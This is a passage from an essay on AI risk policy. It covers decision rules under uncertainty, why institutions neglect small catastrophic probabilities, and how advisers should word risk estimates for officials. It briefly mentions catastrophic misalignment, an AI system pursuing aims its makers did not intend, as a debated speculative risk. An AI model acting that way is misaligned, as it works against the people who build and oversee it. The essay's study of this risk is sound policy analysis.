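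They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so a government would need ever harsher controls to keep models scarce. If it succeeded, they say, a few companies would supply everyone, and a flaw in one model would expose every service built on it. Similarly, computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They add that fewer outside researchers could examine scarce models, and defenders would lose tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems. If a model then leaked, society would be poorly protected because it had neglected its other defenses.

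Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could help release an uncontrollable superintelligence if it isn't. They conclude that compromise between the two views is unlikely to work. They still recommend cautiously promoting open models for now, while being ready to change course.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about the labour market in 2035, but that the important question is whether AI *might* change human life more than any earlier technology. Someone can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about what is most likely and still want protection in case they are wrong. They aren't defending the central forecast themselves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that institutions will have to react to effects nobody can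 foresee and shouldn't rely on "the false comfort of prediction".

They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, a speculative risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements effectively ruled that out. The example suggests funding the research that could resolve a speculative risk. It is less helpful on timing, because astronomers had seven years to look and nobody knows how long AI researchers have.

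The remaining argument is a serious objection to restricting access. An official considering a licensing rule should ask how it would affect defenders, and what would protect the public if a restricted model leaked. The objection doesn't apply to spending on defences, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to increase.

### What reasonable people can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, an objection that would hold even if restrictions worked. A company that has to withhold an open model is entitled to an explanation, and a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 3% doesn't provide one. The principle applies to licences and bans, but not in the same way to funding research or defences, which takes taxpayers' money without forbidding anything.

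Taken literally, this argument would rule out much existing law. Drug regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker shows that it works and is reasonably safe, although some dying patients would gladly accept the risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for research that combined DNA from different species. No accident had happened, and scientists disagreed about whether one was likely. The agency relaxed the rules over the following years as evidence of safety built up. Reasonable people disputed the danger, but they could see the reasons for the rules and had a way to get them changed.

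Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more flexible test in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from May 2026. They regard an intervention as extraordinary to the extent that it:

- restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers.

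The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Precaution is therefore allowed, but at a higher price.

Two of their historical examples support the objection. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a back door into private messages. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

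Other examples are less clear. Nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The essay grants that it was at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. It also calls American export controls on AI chips a modest intervention, even though they restrict companies before any harm has occurred and the chipmakers would not be the ones causing it. The essay therefore tolerates a policy with two of the three features. Deciding whether the justification is strong enough still requires judging how likely and how severe the harm is.

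The objection also leaves out the people whom inaction would put at risk. Kolt (2024) points out that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the harm it does to society. If a company takes a 1% risk with everyone's lives, the rest of the population can reasonably reject that too. A government that leaves the company alone has decided who will bear the risk, and it owes those people a justification as well.

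An adviser can answer much of the objection by showing that a restriction passes the cost-loss test on the sceptics' own forecast. Ignoring the objection creates practical problems. Narayanan and Kapoor report that California's AI safety bill united its opponents in 2024, and that many opponents with no commercial interest thought the government was exceeding its authority.

### Other rules for making the decision

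Officials who distrust probabilities sometimes turn to rules that don't use them, but these rules often lead to different choices. Suppose a government must choose between letting AI companies carry on as they are, requiring safety tests before each major release, and banning the most advanced systems for ten years. The losses below are invented and include the benefits that each choice delays.

| Choice | Loss if AI turns out safe | Loss if AI turns out dangerous |
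|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $0 | $10 trillion |
| Require tests | $10 billion | $4 trillion |
| Ban for ten years | $3 trillion | $3 trillion |

An official who plans on the most likely outcome, that AI is safe, will carry on, but one who minimises expected loss needs an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 1%, the expected cost is $100 billion for carrying on, about $50 billion for testing and $3 trillion for the ban, so testing is best. Carrying on is best below about 0.17%, and the ban is best above about 75%.

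Under the maximin rule, the official ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are $10 trillion, $4 trillion and $3 trillion, so the official would choose the ban even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

Under minimax regret, the official chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. If AI is safe, carrying on would have been best, and the regret is $3 trillion for the ban and $10 billion for the tests. If AI is dangerous, the ban would have been best, and the regret is $7 trillion for carrying on and $1 trillion for the tests. The official therefore chooses the tests, for which the regret is at most $1 trillion.

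Different versions of the precautionary principle lead to different policies. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains a weak version. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Extended to AI, this means that a lack of full certainty can't justify rejecting the tests. It doesn't require the tests, though, because someone still has to show that they are cost-effective. A strong version puts the burden of proof on the developer and leads to the ban.

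| Rule | Choice | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome | Carry on | Whether the danger is more or less likely than not |
| Expected loss | Tests, at 1% | The probability and the size of every loss |
| Maximin | Ban | The worst outcome on the list for each option |
| Minimax regret | Tests | The gap between each option and the best one |
| Weak precaution | Tests permitted | What counts as cost-effective |
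| Strong precaution | Ban | Who has to prove what |

Maximin is easy to manipulate, because whoever lists the possible disasters can decide the policy, however improbable those disasters are. Suppose someone adds a third possibility, in which a ban lets a careless rival overtake and cause the $10 trillion catastrophe. The ban's worst outcome is now a loss of $13 trillion, so an official using maximin switches to testing. If someone else claims that even testing would lose the lead, its worst outcome becomes a loss of $10.01 trillion, and the same official decides to carry on. This is a numerical example of the paralysis Sunstein describes.

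The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to limit the rule to suitable cases in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), building on conditions set out by John Rawls. He thinks maximin is reasonable when:

1. decision-makers have no reliable probabilities
2. they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
3. the other options have outcomes they could not accept
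4. the outcomes on the list are realistic.

The ban fails the second condition for anyone who takes Bostrom's cures seriously, because $3 trillion of benefits is a lot to give up. The tests come much closer to meeting all four conditions. If the choice is only between testing and carrying on, the official gives up at most $10 billion by testing, while carrying on could lead to a loss many people would find unacceptable. Most people who distrust the published forecasts would agree the first condition holds.

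The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. An official who accepts a rogue AI as realistic but dismisses a careless rival, or the reverse, needs a reason, and the obvious reason is that one is more probable than the other. Still, judging that a danger is realistic is easier than choosing between 0.1% and 3%, so Gardiner's version may suit an official who takes the danger seriously but won't put a number on it.

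## Why institutions do not act on small probabilities

An official can accept that a measure passes the cost-loss test and still not act. People misjudge small probabilities, organisations lose information before it reaches their leaders, and elections and lobbying give politicians reasons not to act on a remote risk. Most of the evidence concerns homeowners, students and voters, so it suggests where to look for obstacles but cannot prove that a particular minister faces them.

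### How people judge small probabilities

The economist Howard Kunreuther studied why people in flood zones don't insure their homes. One of his explanations is that people have a threshold of concern and treat any probability below it as zero. The threshold in the cost-loss rule, by contrast, falls as the loss grows. A measure that costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100,000 is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 0.01%. Someone with a fixed threshold of 1% would refuse it at 0.5%, which is 50 times the break-even point.

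*Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks* (Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2015) surveyed more than 1,000 homeowners in flood-prone parts of New York City the year after Hurricane Sandy. When Sandy struck, only 20% of households in the flooded area had flood insurance. The paper compared the owners' answers with estimates from a model that simulated 549 storms. Most owners overestimated the chance of a flood but underestimated the damage. Owners were more likely to underestimate the damage if they thought the chance of a flood was below their threshold of concern, worried little about flooding or trusted the city to manage it.

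Hurricane Sandy may have raised the owners' estimates of the probability. The survey also can't show whether a threshold stops people thinking about damage, or whether people who expect little damage see no reason to worry. Still, it suggests that some officials who dismiss a risk need to hear more about the harm than about the probability. A threshold saves time, since nobody can investigate every remote danger, but it lets an official dismiss a catastrophe as too unlikely without asking how much harm it would do. An adviser can check whether an official is using a threshold by asking whether ten times as many deaths would change the official's answer.

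Experience can also make a rare event seem less likely than it is. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half read the odds. The others pressed two on-screen buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, then chose one for real money.

One of the choices resembled buying insurance. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, an expected loss of 3.2. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled outcomes by pressing buttons. Across all six choices, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. The typical student in the button group pressed only about 15 times in total before choosing, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its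 probability implied.

The stakes were only two cents a point, and a 10% chance is hardly rare. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Fox and Hadar attributed the result to small samples, in which rare events often fail to appear. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight rare events even when small samples are accounted for. A fuller record of past events should correct the mistake if small samples are the only cause, but it may not be enough otherwise.

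Officials also have small samples. If a disaster has a 1% chance of occurring each year, an official has an 82% chance of never seeing it in a 20-year career. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so a long career offers only examples of warnings that came to nothing. Officials who rely on experience will often answer a forecast with a story from their own careers, such as an earlier technology scare that passed.

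People can also overreact to small probabilities. The students who read the odds acted as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, as prospect theory, a leading psychological account of risky choice, predicts. Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*, studied more than 100,000 households that did buy flood insurance. Standard economic theory predicts that they would choose a high deductible (the part of a loss they pay themselves) and limited cover. They chose low deductibles and extensive cover instead, and the researchers could explain these choices better by assuming that people distort probabilities.

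Strong emotion can make people ignore probability altogether, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. People who vividly picture a terrible outcome may react in much the same way whether its chance is one in ten or one in 1,000. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney took the view that government had to act even on a remote risk if the consequences were grave enough, which became known as the "1 percent doctrine" (Sanger and Volz, 2026, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). The cost-loss rule can support such a policy, but only after someone has checked what the action costs and how much of the risk it removes.

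| What the official is relying on | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| A probability in a briefing | Giving a rare event too much weight |
| A long career without a disaster | Giving it too little |
| A belief that the chance is too small to bother with | Treating it as zero |
| A recent disaster or a frightening story | Ignoring the probability and demanding protection |

The same official may make different mistakes at different times, and their reaction can change with the wording of a probability. The clearest sign of probability neglect is a demand for drastic action from someone who hasn't asked how much it would reduce the risk. An adviser who wants action may be tempted to encourage this reaction, but it can lead to a harmful ban as easily as to a useful test.

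### How the tail disappears on the way to the minister

Even an official who judges probabilities well can judge only the ones they receive. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described "uncertainty absorption", in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. Readers can then do little to check it and must trust whoever wrote it.

The documents in this example are invented, but the analyst's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey.

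| Document | What it tells the next reader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note | The median expert puts the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. We give rapid progress a one in five chance, so our estimate is 1.8%. | How widely the experts disagreed |
| Team leader's summary | Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 2% by 2050. | The size of the catastrophe, the two scenarios and the analyst's own guess |
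| Director's risk list | AI catastrophe: likelihood low, impact severe. | The probability and the period |
| Department's briefing | A severe AI incident is unlikely before 2030. | The risk after 2030 |
| Minister's plan | AI will raise productivity and its risks are manageable. | The catastrophe |

Each writer has a reasonable excuse. The director has 40 other risks to list, and the department is preparing a budget that ends in 2030. On the analyst's assumptions, the chance of a catastrophe by then is only about 0.26%. But the word "low" on the director's list could mean 2% or 0.01%. If the analyst later raises the estimate from 1.8% to 5%, the word will probably stay the same, so the minister won't hear about the change.

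The levee builders at Grand Forks similarly received the 49-foot forecast without its margin of error. Summaries can also exaggerate a risk. An analyst may write that intelligence "does not rule out" an attack, and a minister may read in the summary that the country faces a threat of one.

Ministers don't have time to read all the evidence, so some uncertainty absorption is unavoidable. A communicator can find out how much has occurred by asking what probability "low" stands for, over what period, and who chose the word. If the minister's office has to ask the department and the department has to ask the analyst, information about the tail risk was lost between the analyst and the minister's office. Comparing the analyst's note with the final briefing will show where it was lost.

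### Whose job and whose budget

A minister who is aware of a small risk of catastrophe may still regard it as someone else's responsibility. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that a response to an AI failure would involve regulators, AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of critical infrastructure, and that nobody has authority over all of them. The US Congress has a similar problem. Sanger and Volz report that no single committee is well placed to take the lead, because AI affects jobs and the military as well as technology.

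When responsibility for a risk is divided among departments, a government can fail to adopt a measure that would pay for itself. Suppose a $100 million testing programme would reduce expected losses by $30 million in each of five departments' areas. The government as a whole would gain $50 million, but any department that paid for the programme alone would lose $70 million by its own accounts, so each could honestly report that it was poor value.

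Uncertainty about the danger makes sharing the cost harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must invest together to avoid crossing a dangerous climate threshold. When they don't know where the threshold is, investment collapses, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each player expects the others to hold back, and a contribution that nobody else matches is wasted. One way to detect this problem is to ask several departments separately who would take charge on the first day of an AI emergency. If their answers differ, or if officials keep forwarding an enquiry to one another, responsibility is unclear.

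Institutions can also reject a good measure because of their budget cycles. On the superforecasters' figures, removing 1% of the risk of a catastrophe was worth about $25 billion over the period to 2050 but only $0.34 billion over the period to 2030. A $1 billion programme that removed this much risk would pass the cost-loss test in a plan that runs to 2050 and fail it in a budget that ends in 2030. The official who rejects it may have calculated correctly but over the wrong period, which is easy to spot because the written case will count costs and benefits only up to the end of the budget.

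### Blame for false alarms and missed warnings

Officials also have their own careers to consider. Let f be the blame an official suffers for a false alarm and m the blame for failing to warn of a catastrophe that happens. If p is the probability of catastrophe, warning is the safer choice for the official when:

p × m > (1 − p) × f, or p > f / (f + m)

Suppose an official would get 20 times as much blame for a missed warning as for a false alarm. Staying silent then carries less expected blame than warning unless the probability of catastrophe is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If a protective measure would pass the cost-loss test at 1%, the official has a reason to say nothing about any risk between 1% and 4.8%. If the official has only a one in five chance of still being in the job when the catastrophe happens, the expected blame for a missed warning falls to four times the blame for a false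 alarm, and the threshold rises to 20%.

These multiples are invented, and the balance of blame can reverse. After a major attack, failing to warn of the next one might bring 200 times as much blame as a false alarm. Warning then becomes the safer choice for officials at any probability above about 0.5%, so they may raise too many alarms.

Mengesha writes that when organisations set thresholds for responding to AI risks, false alarms damage their credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed dangers let harm build up undetected. An official who prevents a catastrophe may be blamed for raising a false alarm, since nobody can see what would otherwise have happened.

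To judge whether officials in a department risk their careers by giving warnings, a communicator can ask what happened to the last person there whose warning came to nothing, and to the last one who missed something. An official who talks freely about a danger but keeps it out of written advice also suggests that the risk exists.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for natural disasters. They used data on the country's 3,141 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they compared changes in the vote for the president's party with changes in federal disaster spending over the previous three years, allowing for disaster damage and national swings.

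When disaster relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training, had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

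Yet preparedness appeared to be excellent value. Increasing spending on it by 1%, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next four-year election cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar spent therefore saved $7.37, or about $15 once later years are included. The estimate is imprecise. Given its standard error, the first-cycle saving could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. It is also an average over past projects, so the next project would save less if the government chose the most urgent ones first.

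Healy and Malhotra found that voters ignored preparedness even when a project started and finished within one presidential term, so doubts about which president deserved the credit don't explain the result. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. The benefits of an AI testing institute would all be shared, so it may be even harder to win votes by funding one than by funding flood relief.

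*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) questions whether voters undervalue prevention. The researchers surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

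People may be more generous in a survey than in a polling booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 referendums on disaster prevention on general election ballots, and voters approved nine of them (82%). The approval rate for legislatures' referendums on all subjects was 75%. With only 11 cases, that difference is less than one referendum, so the results show that prevention can win approval but not that it is unusually popular.

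The two studies can both be right, because respondents in the survey knew what each governor had spent, while real voters see relief on the news and may never hear about a strengthened levee. Gilens and colleagues also cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, so voters have little chance to reward it. Neither study covered AI, and voters who support flood defences may feel differently about a danger that has never occurred.

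A communicator can ask a legislator what share of their constituents would put prevention first, and compare the answer with a poll. A large gap suggests that the legislator has misjudged voters, which better information might correct. If the legislator knows the polling but says nobody will notice a prevention programme, the obstacle is a lack of publicity.

### Learning from disasters that have not happened

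Politicians also have little experience of rare catastrophes, and reform usually follows experience. When fishing fleets exhaust a shared fishery, people see the damage and can learn to limit the catch. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) contrasts such problems with rare catastrophic risks, which give societies little or no chance to learn. He argues that experts tend to worry about these risks more than the public does, whereas the public tends to worry more than experts about dangers it has experienced.

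The pattern seems to fit AI in Congress. Sanger and Volz report that until September 2026, many lawmakers paid attention to AI mainly because their constituents disliked new data centres. People who live near a data centre can see it and complain about it, while warnings of catastrophe come mostly from specialists.

Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for early precaution than uncertainty is. He also warns that precautions need careful analysis, because they can divert attention from more important problems or create new catastrophic risks. One way to find out whether a department waits for a disaster before acting is to look at which events led to its existing rules. If every rule followed a disaster, the department may have no routine for acting before one. A legislator's staff can also say how many letters they receive about AI and what the writers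 complain about.

### Organised interests

The benefits of reducing a catastrophic risk are spread across everyone, while the costs fall on a few organisations. The measure that was worth $25 billion to Americans on the superforecasters' forecast comes to only $73 per person. Few people would campaign for $73, but a company that expects a testing rule to cost it $200 million can afford to hire lobbyists.

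Industry has far more access than other groups to ministers at the United Kingdom's lead department for AI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author examined official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 and found 530 ministerial meetings about AI, 314 of them at that department. Industry voices in the department's meetings outnumbered all others by about 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

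The co-authors declare a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft of the article, which recommends giving ControlAI more money. The co-authors acknowledge that ministers meet companies as part of their job, and that the disclosures leave out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers. The count measures access, not what the companies asked for or whether ministers agreed.

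Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the US federal cybersecurity agency until June 2026, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives had called the president to object to possible new policies, which were then changed or dropped. This is only one former official's account, and companies may have good reasons to object, since they know their systems better than the government does.

Organisations that dismiss warnings about AI have interests too. Jensen Huang, who accused the cybersecurity industry of stirring up fear about AI, heads Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers.

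A communicator can check published meeting records and lobbying registers to see who has been talking to a minister, and compare successive drafts of a policy with the companies' public submissions. If a requirement disappears soon after a round of meetings and nobody offers a technical reason, lobbying is a plausible but unproven explanation.

### When officials simply find the argument weak

Some officials have heard the argument, understood it and found it unconvincing, so bias and lobbying do not explain all of advocates' failures to persuade. Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and was worried about losing to China instead. His former AI adviser David Sacks dismissed one prominent warning as an attempt to scare the public. Narayanan and Kapoor make a much more careful case against relying on the probabilities.

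Weak arguments do not fully explain why institutions fail to act on small probabilities. Institutions sometimes act when the evidence is good, as with the Dutch sea defences, whose engineers had records of past storms to work from. But American governments have spent little on preparing for natural disasters, which also have long records, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate a large return. Better evidence about AI would therefore help but might not be enough.

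ControlAI's work in the British Parliament is a more direct test. According to lgonza and a co-author, about 48.5% of the politicians who met the group without already supporting it later signed its statement, which recognises the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation. If the argument were obviously weak, fewer would probably have signed. However, politicians who agree to a meeting may be unusually open to the argument, and signing a statement commits them to much less than voting for a budget. About half didn't sign, and some of them may have found the argument weak.

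Both explanations can apply within one government. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the Trump administration wanted to do more about AI safety but were unwilling to cross the president. The president appears to have rejected the argument, while the people who wanted to do more had accepted it but feared the consequences of acting on it. A better argument might change his mind, but they would need his permission or some protection from blame before they acted.

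To find out whether an official doubts the argument or faces some other obstacle, a communicator can set out the argument in steps, as Carlsmith did, and ask which one the official rejects. Someone who finds the argument weak should be able to pick a step and say what evidence would change their mind. They deserve an answer to that objection rather than speculation about their psychology. Someone who accepts every step and then starts talking about the budget or the minister's mood is probably facing one of the other obstacles. The test can fail, because an official may give an intellectual objection to avoid admitting a political one. If an official repeatedly concedes a point and immediately raises another, the communicator may want to ask what would happen to the official if they agreed.

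## Wording the probability

An official willing to consider a small chance of catastrophe still has to understand how small it is. A writer can express the same estimate as "unlikely", 5%, a range, or one chance in 20 by 2050, and readers draw different conclusions from each. Researchers have tested most of these choices, though usually on familiar subjects such as weather and climate.

### Words or numbers

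In March 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

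Kent's remedy was a short list of terms, each with a number attached. The lowest, "almost certainly not", meant 7%, give or take five points. Much of the argument about AI concerns probabilities in or below that range. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the AI experts gave 12%. Both count as "almost certainly not", but a measure that breaks even at 5% is worth buying only on the experts' forecast. Agreed definitions are also rare. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people understood such terms and found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement on the others.

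Kent left one word, "possible", without a number. He reserved it for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, as a cue for contingency planning, and warned that it would lose its effect if used too often. An adviser who distrusts every published estimate of AI risk could use the word the same way.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives its probability terms numerical definitions, such as above 90% for "very likely". *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a test of these terms in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the scientists intended, so readers of "very unlikely" overestimated the event's probability. In a brief on AI, the same phrase could lead one official to overestimate the risk and another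 to treat it as zero.

Showing the numerical range beside each term helped, but not enough. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news report on the study, 27% of people understood the terms as intended when they could look them up in a table, and 40% did when the range appeared beside the term every time. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) got a similar improvement in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* by redefining the terms to match how people already use them. Budescu recommends attaching a range to every term and narrowing it when the evidence allows. For a brief on AI, it is simpler to give the number and leave out the term.

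### Whether numbers look too exact

Some agencies avoid percentages because they fear leaders will mistake a guess for a measurement. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested that fear on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers. The officials were given proposed operations to consider, such as a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others that the chance was 65%. If percentages create false confidence, the second group should have been more willing to go ahead.

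Among the 208 officials in the main sample, the wording made no detectable difference to support overall. Among the other 199, who read only the hostage case, those who saw percentages were less supportive (4.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.33) and more willing to wait for further information (4.11, compared with 3.14).

The hostage case used chances between 50% and 80%, so it is weak evidence about how an official reads 1%. The effect of any extra caution would also depend on what the brief proposes. It might reduce support for a ten-year ban on advanced AI, or for letting a company release an untested system. A greater desire for information would strengthen the case for a testing institute.

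People had more trouble with numbers when they had to produce them. In a second experiment, people who answered questions about foreign affairs in percentages were more overconfident than people who chose from seven phrases, and the effect was largest among the least accurate. Brief training may reduce such errors. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 security officials. Advisers who put numerical probabilities in briefs need this training at least as much as the ministers who read them.

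### A forecast with or without its uncertainty

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published an experiment in 2012 on whether people make better decisions when a forecast includes a probability. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the method in detail. Students ran an imaginary road company for 120 winter days. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day, and leaving them bare cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was cheaper on average when the chance of freezing was 17% or more. Some students saw only the expected low temperature, while others also saw the chance of freezing. Another group saw the expected low and advice from a computer that followed the 17% rule.

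Among students who began with the more accurate forecasts, those who saw the percentage trusted the forecasts more and fell short of the best possible decisions by an average of $223 a day, compared with $330 for those who saw only the temperature. Advice without a probability brought no significant improvement. The format made no significant difference for students who began with a run of poor forecasts.

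One of LeClerc's results suggests that stating a small probability can discourage people from taking a justified precaution. When the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. They may have felt that a one in five chance was too low to bother with. Of the 155 students who saw the likelihood of frost, only two said they had compared it with the cost-loss ratio.

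An adviser can make that comparison for the reader by stating the threshold beside the probability, as in "1.8%, and the measure is worth its cost above 1%". An official who reads only "1.8%" has to judge by feel whether it is high enough to matter. The brief should also recommend an action. In a later version of the game, students followed the computer's advice more often when it came with a probability.

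### A point or a range

A single figure hides how uncertain the estimate is, but advisers may worry that a range will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text on unemployment, tigers or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave the number of unemployed people in Britain as 1,484,000. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third added only that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

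| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague caution | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly reduce trust in either the number or the writers. The vague caution reduced trust in both, though its effect on trust in the writers disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found a similar result when they tested Covid-19 figures on 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it made no difference to trust in the source. However, between 8% and 20% of people in earlier studies took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and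 science*.

These ranges described present facts and were narrow. The unemployment figure could be off by about 5% in either direction, whereas the sceptical and concerned groups that Lohn cites differ by a factor of 250 on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. An official who sees "0.1% to 25%" may reasonably conclude that nobody knows the probability. An experiment on unemployment can't show whether that official will still trust the adviser.

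What the ends of the range stand for also matters. The CIA's deputy director put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the compound at 60% before the raid that killed him, and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later described it as a "55-45 situation". Merging figures that close together loses little except the reasons for the disagreement. But the midpoint of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.5%, which is not the typical view of either group. A brief should give both figures, identify who holds each, and show whether the proposed measure passes the cost-loss test on both. Belief and Plausibility can then show how much of each figure rests on ignorance.

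### Over what period

A constant risk of 0.2% a year sounds negligible. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.998, so the chance of getting through 30 in a row is 0.998 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 94.2%. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in those years is therefore:

1 − 0.998³⁰ = about 5.8%

Stating a risk over a longer period changes how people respond to it. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) put an American's chance of dying in a car at about one in 3.5 million for a single trip, but about 1% over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. People who read the lifetime figures said they were more favourable to seat belts, though the study did not record whether they later wore them. *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) similarly found that people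 who read a flood risk stated over 30 years thought it more dangerous than people who read it stated for one year.

Stating the probability over a longer period may work by raising it above people's threshold of concern. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) describes laboratory experiments in which many people offered nothing for insurance because the chance of a loss seemed so small.

An adviser can't safely convert a yearly AI risk figure into a 30-year one, or the reverse, because the risk may not be constant. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2050. If the risk were spread evenly over the 28 years to 2050, the chance by 2030 would be about 1.5%, roughly four times their forecast. They expected most of the danger to come later, presumably with more capable systems.

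Ignorance causes a larger error. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that advanced AI is so hard to control that it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and otherwise it is safe. The risk in the first year is 0.2%, as before. But the risk over 30 years is only about 1%, because there are 99 chances in 100 that AI poses no danger in any year. Each year without a catastrophe would also be evidence that AI is safe. The formula's 5.8% assumes that every year brings the same, independent chance of disaster, as with frost or car accidents. An adviser should quote only periods that the forecasters were asked about, and choose the one closest to the life of the proposed measure.

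### Comparisons with familiar risks

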